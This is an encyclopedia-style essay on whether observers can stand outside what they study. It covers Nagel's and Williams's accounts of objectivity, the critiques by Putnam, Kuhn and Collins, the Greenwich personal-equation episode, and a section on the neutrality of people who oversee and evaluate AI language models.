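# The view from nowhere: whether an observer can stand outside the system it studies or aligns

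## What is the view from nowhere?

The view from nowhere is the ideal of seeing and judging the world from no particular standpoint. The name comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose book *The View from Nowhere* (1986) starts from the fact that people can think about the world from a vantage point that is "nowhere in particular", although each of them is a particular person in a particular place.

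In practice, people rely on this ideal when they claim that someone can study, judge or correct a system from outside it. Scientists make this claim about nature, judges about the parties to a dispute, and auditors about the firms whose books they check. Companies and governments now make it about artificial intelligence (AI) when they appoint people to test an AI system and correct it where it goes wrong. All these people belong to the world they examine, and some helped make the thing they are examining. Whether they stand outside it depends on what "outside" means, and the word has at least four meanings that are easy to confuse.

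### Stepping back

Nagel developed the idea some years before the book, in three lectures at Oxford. *The Limits of Objectivity* (Nagel, 1979) treats objectivity as a method of understanding. To understand something more objectively, a person steps back from her present view of it and forms a new conception of that view and its relation to the world. The old view then counts as an appearance, which the new conception can correct or confirm. She can repeat this step. For example, a passenger sees the station slide backwards past her window. She steps back and thinks of herself as sitting in a train that has begun to move, which explains why the station seemed to slide. She steps back again and sees that the platform is also moving, because the Earth is spinning.

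On this account, objectivity is a style of understanding rather than a property that some things have and others lack. The British philosopher Bernard Williams describes it this way in *A Passion for the Beyond*, a review of Nagel's book. An objective account of a point of view is one that is not given from that point of view.

Nagel's main example is the physical picture of the world, which he reaches in three steps. A warm room will do to illustrate them.

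1. We notice that things cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies, and that our bodies are physical things too. The room feels warm because its air acts on our skin.
2. We realise that whatever does this to us also acts on things that perceive nothing, and can exist with nobody there to feel it. The same air softens butter in an empty kitchen. So its true nature must be separable from the feeling of warmth, and need not resemble that feeling at all.
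3. We try to form a conception of that nature which leaves out how it appears to us or to any other kind of perceiver. For warm air, the physicists' answer is the energy of moving molecules.

The final picture leaves out colours, tastes, smells and felt warmth, which philosophers call secondary qualities. Primary qualities such as shape, size and motion remain, and physics describes these by their structure. Nagel calls this world centreless, because no place in it is privileged, and in a sense featureless. Creatures with quite different senses could share this picture with us if they could reason and do mathematics.

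For Nagel, an observer steps back by including himself in his picture of the world. He treats his own experiences as data about one person among others, and asks what the world must be like for it to appear to that person as it does. He stays where he was in the world and takes that position into account.

Nagel applies the same method to values, where stepping back produces a new set of values instead of beliefs. A person keeps some of their original reasons for acting, comes to see others as mere appearances, and may find new ones. He does not think the method captures everything, in ethics or anywhere else.

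Williams had proposed a related idea, the absolute conception, in a 1978 book on Descartes. It is a description of the world "as it is anyway", as independent as possible of the local perspectives and peculiarities of the people who form it. It must also explain how different points of view on the world arise, and how anyone could arrive at the absolute conception itself.

The view from nowhere rests on the ordinary thought that things exist whether or not anyone observes them. Cottingham's example, in *Pure Enquiry, the Absolute Conception, and Convergence*, is milk that is in the fridge whether or not anyone opens the door to look. The view is also meant to explain how things appear to different observers, which is a less familiar demand. Hilary Putnam rejected the absolute conception, but he illustrates this demand clearly in his lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of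 the World*. Elmer stands on a hill and looks down at Ermintrude, and each looks tiny to the other. A single description of the sizes and positions of the bodies and the light sources, together with the laws of optics, explains both appearances without anyone having to decide which of the two sees correctly.

Williams (2000), in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, restates his proposal that people who reflect on their own concepts may be able to recognise, from inside their own thinking, that some depend on human peculiarities more than others do. "Green" depends on having eyes like ours in a way that "mass" does not. Putnam took Williams to want a description of the world that used no human concepts, which Williams denied. Philosophers still dispute whether anyone could finish sorting concepts this way, or whether the idea of finishing makes sense.

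The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives four purposes for a view from nowhere. It would settle disagreements, since the facts would determine which of two observers was right. It would explain why things happen and why they look different from different places. It would also support predictions and help people manipulate and control what they have understood.

The same entry adds that the absolute conception is at best sufficient for each of these purposes, never necessary. A rule that the person of higher rank is always right would also settle disagreements, though unsatisfactorily. Harbour masters used tide tables long before anyone could explain the tides. So a person who needs a reliable prediction, or a way to stop a machine from doing damage, may be able to get it without a view from nowhere. But she would lose the assurance that her success rests on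 how things are rather than on a rule of thumb that may fail when conditions change.

### Four meanings of "outside"

An observer has causal separation when she neither changes the system nor is changed by it. Someone watching a recording of last week's football match comes close, since she can't change the result. But learning anything from the match changes her a little, so no observer can be completely separated from what she observes.

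A description is free from standpoint if it does not depend on who gives it. "The chemist's is on the left" is true for people walking up the street but not for people walking down it, whereas "The chemist's is on the north side" is true for everybody.

Completeness means that the observer can represent the whole system, including herself. For example, an uncle who takes the family photograph at a wedding is missing from it. He can set a timer and join the others, but the camera will still be missing from the picture.

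Impartiality is a quality of judges. An impartial judge has no stake in the verdict and favours no party's contested values. A mother who referees her daughter's match is not impartial, because she has a stake in the result. A mediator between two neighbours, one of whom wants light and the other privacy, may have nothing to gain either way, but he is not impartial if he assumes that light matters more.

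An observer can have one of these without the others. The woman with the recording may be a fanatical supporter, almost entirely separate from the match but not impartial. A good referee is impartial, even though he runs about the pitch, sees each tackle from one angle and sometimes gets in the way of the ball. A daughter who settles her late father's estate may know every item in it, including her own share, and still stand to gain from the values she puts on them. So someone who proves that an observer is physically part of the system has shown that she lacks causal separation, but not that her description is wrong or her verdict unfair.

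### A thermometer in hot water

A small calculation shows how far apart "inside" and "wrong" can be. Take a thermometer at 20°C with the heat capacity of 5 g of water, which means that warming it by one degree takes as much heat as warming 5 g of water by one degree. Somebody puts it into 100 g of water at 60°C. Heat flows from the water into the thermometer until both reach the same temperature, T. If no heat escapes into the cup or the air, the heat that the water loses equals the heat that the thermometer gains:

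100 × (60 − T) = 5 × (T − 20)

This gives T = 6100 ÷ 105, or about 58.1°C. The thermometer works correctly, and the water is now at 58.1°C. But the person wanted to know how hot the water was before she measured it, and the reading is almost two degrees off because the measurement changed the water's temperature.

She can correct the reading if she knows the thermometer's heat capacity and starting temperature. The thermometer warmed by 38.1 degrees, drawing heat from water with twenty times its heat capacity, so the water cooled by a twentieth as much, or 1.9 degrees. Adding 1.9 to 58.1 gives the water's original temperature, 60°C. Physics students do this calculation routinely. In one textbook problem that Dychko explains on video, a glass thermometer reads 41.8°C and the water was originally at 42.7°C.

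The correction is a small-scale example of Nagel's stepping back. The observer treats the reading as an appearance, includes the thermometer as another object that exchanges heat, and forms a new conception that explains why the old one was inaccurate. She stays inside the system throughout. She could also have made the disturbance negligible by measuring more water, since the same thermometer would cool 10 kg by only two hundredths of a degree.

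But her correction depends on knowing the thermometer's heat capacity. If she believed that the thermometer was equivalent to 4 g of water instead of 5, she would calculate 59.6°C and have no warning of the error. She also relies on water giving up heat by the same law, whoever holds the thermometer and whatever she hopes to find. When nobody knows how a system responds to its observer, the observer can't calculate how much to add back.

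### Overseers of AI systems

Most of the argument about overseeing AI concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers build a language model as a network of simple connected units, rather than writing out rules for producing and working with text. They then run enormous quantities of text through the network, usually with the task of predicting what comes next. When a prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights. This stage, called pre-training, lasts weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

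Pre-training gives a model a broad range of information but does not make it helpful or polite, so developers train it further. In training on human feedback, people judge the model's answers, for instance by choosing the better of two, and developers turn these judgements into a reward signal. They use this signal to adjust the model's weights so that it gives more of the sort of answer people preferred. For mathematics and programming, developers can base the reward on a check with a definite result, such as whether a proof is correct.

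Much of this work aims at alignment, which Bengio and colleagues define as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They note that these humans may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. An evaluation is a systematic assessment, before or after release, of what a system can do, how well it performs, where it is vulnerable or what effects it may have. An overseer is a person or institution that assesses an AI system and can also correct, restrict or stop it. In a strict form of oversight, with a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves the system's actions before it carries them out.

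An overseer is unlikely to be neutral in every sense. Causal separation would require that she had no part in making the model and that the model had no influence on her. The people who rate answers during training lack this separation by design, since their ratings are meant to put their preferences into the weights. If the developer then evaluates the model by asking similar people whether they like its answers, high ratings partly reflect that training. Completeness would require an account of the model, of how its developers made it and of her own effect on it. Outsiders are far from having such an account. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most of the advanced models.

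Another difficulty with freedom from standpoint appears when people call a model biased. Bias is deviation from a standard, as *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) points out. A law or a benchmark can supply that standard for a system that makes decisions about people. The paper argues that nothing supplies one for a language model in general use, because there is no decision to audit and no alternative output to compare. It also cites a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of the term.

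They use "nowhere" to describe the position of the companies that sell the models, which is that the product is an even-handed instrument with no position of its own, apart from some bias that further work may reduce. They hold instead that every model's output reflects a position, shaped by the collected texts, the raters, the developer's written specification, the business that deploys the model and the conversation in progress. If they are right, an overseer who sets out to remove bias has to choose a standard and answer for the choice, because she cannot find the correct one just by observing the world.

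How much this matters depends on the task. The validity of a proof does not depend on who checks it, and an evaluator can test whether a model writes working code by running the code. The argument is much stronger when the evaluator asks whether a summary of a strike is fair to both sides, or whether an answer about religion is respectful.

Impartiality is the hardest to arrange. A developer's own testers work for a company that wants to sell the model. Testers paid by someone else don't have that stake, but the definition of alignment doesn't specify whose intentions the model should follow when a user asks for something the developer forbids or a community finds offensive, so they still have to decide.

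## Can any description be free of a point of view?

Even "The chemist's is on the north side", which is true for people walking either way along the street, helps only someone who knows which town and street the speaker means. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could remove every such dependence and describe part of the world from no point of view.

### Two arguments that it is possible

Williams's argument for the absolute conception begins with two people who know different things. Thornton's teaching notes, *Knowledge is objective*, use the weather in Preston and Kendal as an example. Suppose Ann in Preston knows it is raining, while Bob in Kendal knows it is dry.

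1. Knowledge is of something that is there whether or not anyone knows it. The rain falls on Preston even if Ann has the curtains drawn.
2. "It's raining" and "It's dry" sound contradictory, but both are knowledge, so they must fit together as reports about one world. It must be possible to explain how they do.
3. The explanation puts both reports into a wider description, which mentions two towns about forty miles apart, a bank of cloud over one of them and an observer in each.
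4. This wider description is still somebody's. It uses that person's concepts and relies on assumptions about how weather works. If it is knowledge, it too must fit together with everything else that counts as knowledge, and someone must be able to explain how.
5. If we could form no conception of how all these descriptions relate to the world, we would not understand what they describe, and step 1 would mean nothing.
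6. So if knowledge is possible at all, the absolute conception must be possible. It has to explain each partial view and also itself, because people's arriving at it is one more event in the world.

The blog post *Williams' absolute conception* (2010) sets out a difficulty that Williams immediately raised for his own argument. If we say that the absolute conception is a conception of whatever all these descriptions describe, we have said nothing informative. If we instead fill in the details, with atoms and fields for example, we have only added our own description to the others, and we have no independent reason to rank it above them.

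Williams tried to avoid this difficulty by describing where inquiry is heading without claiming that it has arrived. Cottingham traces the idea to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who thought that human opinion tends in the long run towards a settled form, free of each person's accidental limitations. Williams thought investigators could converge on physics in particular, because its concepts don't reflect anybody's local interests, tastes or sense organs. But *Williams' absolute conception* reports the philosopher John McDowell's objection that the difficulty returns. If "science" means whatever gives us access to reality, the answer is empty again, and if it means the methods of particular laboratories, we are back with one particular picture.

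There is also a gap between steps 4 and 6. Every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Similarly, every description might have a wider one that explains it, without any single description explaining them all. Williams needs the further premise that someone could, in principle, describe the one world as a whole. The blog post raises a simpler doubt about why anyone has to look for a wider description in the first place. Someone who understands "Sootica is in her basket" already knows which fact would make it true, namely that the cat is in her basket.

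The British philosopher A. W. Moore defends a smaller claim in *Points of View* (1997). He defines a representation as anything whose content makes it true or false. A representation is absolute if people could combine its content with that of any other possible representation "by simple addition". This fails when one person says "I am English" and another says "I am German". Nobody can combine what they said by saying "I am English and I am German" without replacing "I" with names. Williams had noticed the same thing about colours in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Two kinds of creature may each know what colour a surface is, yet nobody knows that it is both colours.

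According to Jerry Fodor's review in the London Review of Books, *Cat's Whiskers*, Moore starts from the assumption that all our points of view are on the same world. The rest follows in a few steps:

1. True descriptions of one world can't contradict each other.
2. So it must be possible, at least in principle, to integrate them into one account.
3. Descriptions from incompatible points of view don't combine by simple addition. Whoever integrates them must restate what each gets right in a form that does.

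Moore doesn't argue that anyone has ever produced an absolute representation. He argues that the goal makes sense.

In *The Metaphysics of Perspective*, an essay on a book by the philosopher Barry Stroud, Moore also defends a bolder thesis, that any fact can be conveyed from no point of view. Stroud's work suggests an obvious counterexample, the fact that the Earth is 93 million miles from the Sun. Nobody can refer to the Earth without relying on a place in the universe. Moore agrees that nobody can refer to particular things from nowhere, but he uses "conveying" to mean a sort of implying. Someone could describe in general terms a type of planet that includes the Earth and a type of star that includes the Sun, and say that every such planet lies 93 million miles from such a star. This implies the fact about the Earth without referring to the Earth.

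A person with a standpoint can still give a description that is free of one. Suppose a chemist studies lead because a paint manufacturer pays her to, and writes up her results in English with numbers in base ten. Her interests, language and notation all have a history. But a lead atom has 82 protons no matter who counts them or why, and anyone can combine that statement with any other true statement without adjusting it. Moore argues more generally that "absolute" and "perspectival" apply only to representations, never to the things that people represent. Showing that the chemist has a standpoint therefore does not show that her description has one.

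A description can depend on a point of view without being a matter of opinion, and Fodor complains that Moore confuses the two. What "It's raining" means depends on where and when someone says it, but there is a fact about whether it is raining there and then. With "Callas was better than Tebaldi", however, there may be no fact about which soprano was better.

### Nagel's limits

Nagel defends stepping back as a method but thinks it can't capture everything. The physical picture of the world, which he reaches in the three steps described earlier, sets aside how things look, feel and taste. People still have these experiences, and the picture doesn't account for them.

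He thinks we can do better by looking for a kind of objectivity suited to minds. A person can begin by treating her own point of view as one among many and imagining what other people experience. Then she can form a more general idea of experience that covers creatures whose lives she cannot imagine. For example, scientists might work out the structure of a sense that humans lack by observing animals that have it.

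Even so, Nagel argues, something would be missing. We might have a complete objective account of a cockroach's sense of taste and still not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it. He doesn't think cleverer investigators could overcome this. Either the taste is not real, which he finds absurd, or some of what is real cannot be understood objectively. He concludes that "Objectivity is not reality", and that an objective conception is false if it is presented as complete.

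Too much detachment can also make understanding worse. Nagel borrows from Nietzsche a warning about false objectification, which is taking a more detached view of something that detachment doesn't help us understand. Nagel mainly criticizes philosophers who try to fit the mind into the physical picture of the world. If a dentist decided that pain is nothing more than nerve signals and wincing, any observer could check her description, but it would leave out how the pain feels to her patient.

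Moore and Nagel appear to disagree here, since Moore denies that any part of reality is perspectival. In *The Metaphysics of Perspective* he considers the objection that knowledge from no point of view, however extensive, would tell us nothing about anyone's psychology. He compares such knowledge to a complete history of the world that dates every event but doesn't mark any as past, present or future. That history conveys what is happening now, although a reader who doesn't know today's date can't tell which page to look at. Perhaps a complete description from no point of view would convey the facts about a mind in the same way.

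Moore and Nagel disagree partly because they test a description differently. Moore asks whether it implies the fact, while Nagel asks whether a reader would understand what the experience is like. The description of the cockroach could pass Moore's test and fail Nagel's. But the comparison with dates helps Moore less than it seems to, because a reader of the history who learns that today is 4 May can turn to the right page, while nobody has suggested a similar piece of information from which we could learn how the eggs taste to the cockroach.

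### Putnam on physics and meaning

Someone who rejects the absolute conception may hold that the idea is incoherent, that human beings could never reach such a description, or that they could never know they had reached it. These objections are separate because the idea could be coherent even if human beings could never reach such a description, and they could reach one without being able to know that they had.

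Putnam argues that the absolute conception is incoherent. In *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, he says that physicists could at most predict the "marks and noises" that people make when they state their views. When Ann says that it is raining, a physicist can follow the movement of her throat and the pressure waves in the air, but nothing in his account makes those waves a statement about the weather. Williams required the absolute conception to explain how both it and other views of the world are possible. It would therefore have to explain how a view can be about the world, and physics has no term for that relation.

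Williams couldn't reply that physicists will eventually define meaning, because he agreed that they won't. He had also taken seriously the thesis, which Putnam attributes to the American philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, that no fact fully settles what a person's words refer to. Quine even held that nothing settles whether "Tabitha" refers to his cat or to the whole universe minus the cat.

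Putnam (2001), in *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'*, uses this thesis against the idea of convergence. Two groups of investigators converge when they come to believe the same thing. If what they believe depends on how somebody interprets them, then so does whether they have converged. Williams defined the absolute conception as what investigators would converge on because it is how things are. Putnam therefore argues that, on Williams' own premises, there is an absolute conception only from our local perspective.

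Williams had already given up part of the claim in his book on ethics, where he allows that explanations of beliefs and theories may always remain partly perspectival. The absolute conception would still consist of materials that any competent investigator could use, whatever kind of creature it was. It would also help explain to us, though perhaps not to alien investigators, how human beings can grasp it. Putnam rightly treats this as a retreat, because the absolute conception doesn't explain itself if the explanation of how people reached it lies partly outside it.

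But Putnam's objection succeeds mainly against an absolute conception that is also complete. Putnam says he takes Williams to mean a description of the whole world, and he calls the idea that any single vocabulary could supply one "a metaphysical fantasy". A description can be free of standpoint without being complete. The sentence "a lead atom has 82 protons" leaves out meaning, money and the taste of eggs, but that doesn't make it depend on a standpoint. Putnam thinks the sentence is one of many objective truths, stated in one of many useful vocabularies. He would refuse only to call that vocabulary the one that describes the world as it really is.

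Putnam also doubts that Williams sorted concepts correctly. Williams put "green" among those that depend on human peculiarities. In his lecture, Putnam cites the philosopher Jonathan Westphal, who holds that a surface is green if it reflects little red light in proportion to light of other colours. The boundaries are fuzzy, but a creature with no colour vision could measure that proportion with an instrument. Without our eyes, it would probably have no reason to group surfaces this way. So human interests may explain why we have the concept "green", even if they don't settle which surfaces are green.

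### Observation that depends on theory

Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, raised a different problem in 1962. Theories can converge on how things are only if scientists can use observations to choose between them. Kuhn held that observations are "theory-laden", meaning that scientists perceive and describe what they observe through theories they already hold. He used the word "paradigm" for the problems, assumptions and techniques that a group of scientists shares and works within.

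The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two parts of this claim. The first concerns words. "Mass" and "length" mean different things in Newton's physics and in Einstein's, so a report that uses them already depends on one theory or the other. The second concerns perception. At sunset, Tycho Brahe, who believed that the Earth stood still, saw the Sun go down, while Johannes Kepler, who believed that the Earth turned, saw the horizon come up.

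In its moderate form, theory-ladenness challenges our ability to reach an absolute description, since no observer starts from bare facts. The history of Tycho and Kepler suggests that this obstacle is not always serious. Although Tycho thought the Earth stood still and Kepler thought it moved, Kepler worked out the orbit of Mars from Tycho's measurements. He gave up one of his own models because it missed Tycho's positions by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon.

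Tycho's positions depended on theory too, for instance about how far the atmosphere bends starlight. But they didn't depend on whether the Earth moves, which was the point in dispute. Observations that depend on some theory can still decide between two rival theories, as long as they don't depend on anything the rivals disagree about.

Kuhn's stronger claim is that rival paradigms may have no common measure, so that people who work in different paradigms in some sense live in different worlds. This challenges the coherence of an absolute description because it denies Moore and Williams's shared assumption that there is a single world. Fodor notes that Kuhn's followers would never grant Moore a single ready-made world. They would say that anyone who joins statements from two paradigms into one sentence is using the same words in two senses. Moore can't refute them with an argument that assumes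 one world. If they reject that premise, though, they can't use his conclusion against him, and they have to explain how Kepler could use Tycho's numbers at all.

### The experimenter's regress

A third objection concerns instruments. In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars had responded to gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. This could have meant that Weber was wrong or that their detectors were poor.

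The British sociologist Harry Collins used this dispute as his main case for what he called the experimenter's regress. To know whether a result is correct, physicists need to know whether the apparatus is reliable, but to know that, they need to know whether it gives correct results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Collins thought that facts alone don't break this circle, and that scientists' careers, the interests of their community and their expectations about which work will be fruitful help break it. He held that the world, the apparatus and these social factors produce the results together, not that the results are arbitrary.

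A calculation with invented numbers shows how the circle works. Anna is 90% confident that strong gravitational waves exist, and Ben is only 10% confident. Both think a new detector has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it registers any waves there are, and if it doesn't, it registers nothing. They switch it on and it registers nothing.

For Anna, this leaves three possibilities. There may be waves and a faulty detector (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45), no waves and a working detector (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05), or no waves and a faulty detector (also 0.05). Her confidence in the waves is now 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 82%, and her confidence in the detector has fallen from 50% to 9%, so she attributes the result mostly to a faulty detector. For Ben, who has seen the same result, the same calculation gives 5% for the waves and 47% for the detector.

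The American physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists have good ways out of the circle. They calibrate the apparatus, look for and rule out sources of error, and use instruments whose design rests on well-tested theory. Suppose Anna and Ben first send artificial pulses into the detector, and it registers them so well that both become 95% confident in it. If it then finds no waves, Anna compares a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 that waves exist and the detector is faulty with a probability of 0.1 that there are no waves. Her confidence in the waves drops from 90% to 31%. The pulses broke the circle by letting her check the detector without first knowing whether gravitational waves exist.

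She might still object, much as Weber did, that a real wave differs from an artificial pulse. Other checks are harder to dispute. Weber once announced that his detector and another group's had responded at the same moments, but the two recordings turned out to use different time standards, and the events he had matched were more than four hours apart. A person can recognize this mistake without a theory of gravity or a view about Weber's career.

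Collins answered Franklin that "reasonableness" is itself a social category, which scientists don't get from physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly sides with Collins, saying that Franklin hasn't shown that reasoned judgement guarantees results that reflect the facts alone. That is true, but a guarantee is a lot to ask for. The regress challenges our ability to know that we have an absolute description, and Williams never said we could be certain of having one. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 with laser instruments that could register far weaker waves than Weber's bars could. The waves didn't depend on the judgement physicists had to make that those instruments were reliable.

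### Does the denial refute itself?

Those who think some descriptions are free of standpoint often reply that nobody can consistently deny it. If every claim depends on a standpoint, then so does this one, and it is unclear why anyone with a different standpoint should accept it.

Nagel gave a version of this argument in *The Last Word* (1997). Someone who says that everything is subjective is making either an objective claim or a subjective one. If it is objective, then not everything is subjective, and the claim is false. If it is subjective, it doesn't rule out any objective claim, including the claim that it is objectively false. Nagel thought that attempts to explain away reason fail similarly. A person who argues that arithmetic is only a local habit has to rely on her own reasoning and treat it as more than a local habit.

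Moore sympathised with the spirit of the book, but in *One or Two Dogmas of Objectivism* he criticised Nagel's defence of objective thinking as "too facile". The argument does work against some opponents. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, explains Williams's example, the view that because values belong to particular societies, every society ought to tolerate the values of every other. This view is inconsistent because it is supposed to be both a moral conclusion, which like any other belongs to a particular society, and a conclusion about all moralities, which belongs to none of them.

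Nagel's argument is weaker against a more careful opponent, because "depends on a standpoint" can mean two things. It may mean that whoever makes a claim has a position, a language and some interests. That is true of every claim, including this one, without paradox. But it doesn't follow that the content of every claim depends on a standpoint, as the example of the chemist who studies lead shows. It may instead mean that whether a claim is true varies from one standpoint to another, which is the view Nagel argues against.

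The relativist can answer the objection without contradicting herself by saying that her thesis is true from every standpoint, which isn't the same as being true from none. But the thesis then no longer applies to itself, because it holds for everyone, and this comes close to what Williams wanted from an absolute conception. If she says instead that her thesis is true only from standpoints like hers, she avoids that result, but she can no longer tell Nagel, or anyone else who disagrees, that they are mistaken, only that their views differ from hers.

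Defenders of absolute descriptions face the same test. Moore argues that any fact can be conveyed from no point of view, but he admits in *The Metaphysics of Perspective* that this thesis is itself stated from a point of view, because talk of conveying facts always involves some interpretation. He answers that a thesis about absolute representations can be true without being one. That seems right, since a person can say truly in English that some sentences are in French. In *Points of View*, though, he went further and treated some of what philosophers say about the limits of representation as nonsense that still shows us something. Fodor replied with the philosopher Frank Ramsey's remark that what can't be said "can't be whistled either". He thought Moore should have given up the theory that all meaning depends on an outlook, since Fodor's cat has long whiskers whatever anyone's outlook.

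Nagel's argument doesn't apply to Putnam's pragmatist reply, which makes no universal claim about standpoints and doesn't say that truth varies from one to another. Putnam holds that the fact that the words "the Earth" refer to a planet is as objective as the fact of that planet's distance from the Sun. He denies that one set of objective facts has a special status because physicists can state it. He can still grant, as he does in his lecture, that "hot" relies on a standard drawn partly from human bodies and that a temperature in degrees does not. He makes such comparisons one at a time and doesn't expect them to lead to a single description of everything.

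## How has science dealt with its own observers?

Long before Putnam, astronomers learned to make such comparisons one at a time, because two skilled people watching the same star could regularly record different times for it.

### Late by eight tenths of a second

In January 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook from the observatory at Greenwich. Kinnebrook was timing stars about 0.8 seconds later than Maskelyne did. *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996) describes the task. The observer watched a star drift past five vertical wires in a telescope while a clock beat once a second. For each wire, he noted the star's distance from it at the last beat before the star crossed and the first beat after, and turned the two distances into a fraction of a second. If the wire lay three tenths of the way between the two positions,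 and the earlier beat was the twelfth second, he wrote down 12.3. He then averaged the results.

Maskelyne thought the method was accurate to about a tenth of a second, so an error of 0.8 seconds was serious. Astronomers set the Greenwich clock by these observations, and navigators needed the clock to find their longitude. Maskelyne wrote that his assistant had fallen into "a vitious way of observing", and assumed his own times were correct.

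Nobody has an independent measure of how accurate either man was, but Mollon and Perkins could check each man's consistency from how much his intervals between neighbouring wires varied. The typical spread was 269 milliseconds for Maskelyne in May 1794, and for Kinnebrook 353 that October and 461 a year later, by which time he was rounding most of his readings. So Maskelyne had grounds for complaint, though he may have had other motives. Kinnebrook had broken a wire in the telescope, and shortly before his dismissal he had declined to marry a woman Maskelyne recommended. *‘A Vitious Way of Observing’* (Lund, 2023) adds from Kinnebrook's letters that the two men had argued for months about why their observations disagreed.

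The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel read about the dismissal about twenty years later and drew a different conclusion from Maskelyne's. He reasoned that Kinnebrook must have wanted to match his employer's times, so his failure to do so was involuntary. Bessel began to compare his timings with those of colleagues by observing the same stars. *Constant differences* (Hoffmann, 2007) quotes a letter of May 1823 in which Bessel gave the results to his fellow astronomer Struve. Argelander recorded stars 1.22 seconds later than Bessel, and Walbeck 1.02 seconds later. Struve was 0.22 seconds earlier than Walbeck, and therefore 0.80 seconds later than Bessel. Bessel predicted from these figures that Struve and Argelander, who had not yet been compared, would differ by 1.22 − 0.80 = 0.42 seconds.

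He could not tell which of them was right. In July he wrote to Struve that he was certainly not observing correctly, but at least two of the other three weren't either. There was as much reason to trust one observer as another, so nobody could rely on absolute times.

For many purposes astronomers didn't need absolute times. Another of Bessel's correspondents, Nicolai, pointed out that an observer who is late for one star should be equally late for all of them, so the intervals between stars are still correct. But if Bessel times one star and Argelander the next, the interval is 1.22 seconds too long, and a longitude based on it would be wrong by more than 500 metres at the equator. Nicolai concluded that one observer must not relieve another in the middle of a series. Astronomers who had to combine their results could time the same stars and subtract the difference between their timings.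 They came to call this correction the personal equation.

Rabbitt (2019), in *The speed of thought*, says that the correction worked because the differences were highly consistent over time. But Bessel complained in the same July letter that the difference between himself and Struve had changed, which meant a correction from one year might not hold in the next.

Astronomers later built machines that moved an artificial star across the wires and recorded when it crossed, so they could compare their timings with the machine's instead of with each other's. In *Description of the Personal Equation Machine of the Royal Observatory, Greenwich* (1887), Christie, the Astronomer Royal, presented one he had planned to measure "absolute personal equations" and how they varied with the star's brightness, speed and direction. Kinnebrook's successors could then measure how late their timings were without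 assuming that the Astronomer Royal's were correct, provided that they reacted to an artificial star as they did to a real one.

### The interchangeable observer

The historian Lorraine Daston places the century of the personal equation within a wider change in what scientists expected of one another. *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective* (Daston, 1992) uses the term "aperspectival objectivity" for the ideal of removing from a result whatever is peculiar to the individual who obtained it, so that any observer could replace any other.

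Earlier scientists judged a report partly by who made it. When members of the Paris Academy of Sciences couldn't reproduce the glowing barometers of the eminent mathematician Johann Bernoulli, their secretary blamed the oddity of nature rather than Bernoulli. Yet the Academy rejected many reports of falling meteorites because the witnesses were illiterate peasants.

Daston finds the ideal first in eighteenth-century writing on morals and taste. David Hume advised critics to forget any friendship or quarrel they had with an author. Scientists adopted the ideal in the mid-nineteenth century, when they began to pool measurements with strangers in other countries and to employ assistants with little training. They could no longer judge the character of everyone whose measurements they used, so they wanted measurements that didn't depend on it.

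Scientists lost some skill and useful information when they tried to keep the observer out of their results. An experienced doctor could learn a lot from feeling a patient's pulse, but he couldn't put the sensation into words. The French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey wanted to replace such doctors with a recording instrument that a beginner could use. Observers also stopped reporting that they had a cold or that the telescope was wobbling, even though readers sometimes needed to know.

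Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Peirce, whose idea of convergence influenced Williams, expected individual errors to cancel out as more people investigated. But the four astronomers in Bessel's letter could all have reacted late, which would make their average late too. Their average time is 0.76 seconds later than Bessel's, and the figures don't show whether the star crossed the wire at that moment.

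Aperspectival objectivity is easy to confuse with mechanical objectivity. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces the mechanical kind through scientific atlases, the illustrated reference books of anatomy, botany and other fields. Eighteenth-century atlas makers were proud of their judgement. They chose a typical skeleton, or drew an ideal one that no single body matched. In the later nineteenth century, many of their successors came to distrust such choices, because a scientist might draw what his theory led him to expect. They turned to photographs and self-recording instruments. As Daston and Galison write, "Nonintervention, not verisimilitude, lay at the heart of mechanical objectivity", and the new pictures were not always more lifelike than paintings, which could at least show colour.

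One ideal opposes personal quirks and the other opposes interpretation. Kinnebrook's lateness was a personal quirk, though he had no theory about the stars to confirm. An anatomist who discards photographs of livers that look untypical is interpreting, even if all his colleagues would discard the same ones. According to *Picturing Objectivity* (2006), mechanical objectivity flourished between about 1830 and 1930, after which scientists again asked for expert interpretation. An X-ray machine, for example, produces the same shadow whatever anyone hopes to find, but someone still has to decide whether the shadow is a tumour.

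Neither ideal amounts to Nagel's view from nowhere. Swapping one observer for another won't reveal a mistake that every human observer makes, and a badly designed camera produces errors even without human interpretation.

### What blinding removes

Medical researchers use double-blind trials to deal with observers who hope for a particular result. The researchers randomly assign patients to receive either a drug or something that looks identical, and usually neither the patients nor the people who treat and examine them know who received which.

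Suppose a nurse who believes in a new painkiller unconsciously scores pain 5 points lower on a 100-point scale when she knows a patient has taken it. A useless drug will then appear to work. If she doesn't know who has taken it, she may still score pain too low, but she will do so equally in both groups, and the error disappears when the researchers subtract one average from the other. Nicolai relied on the same arithmetic when he said that an observer who records events late still gets the intervals between them right.

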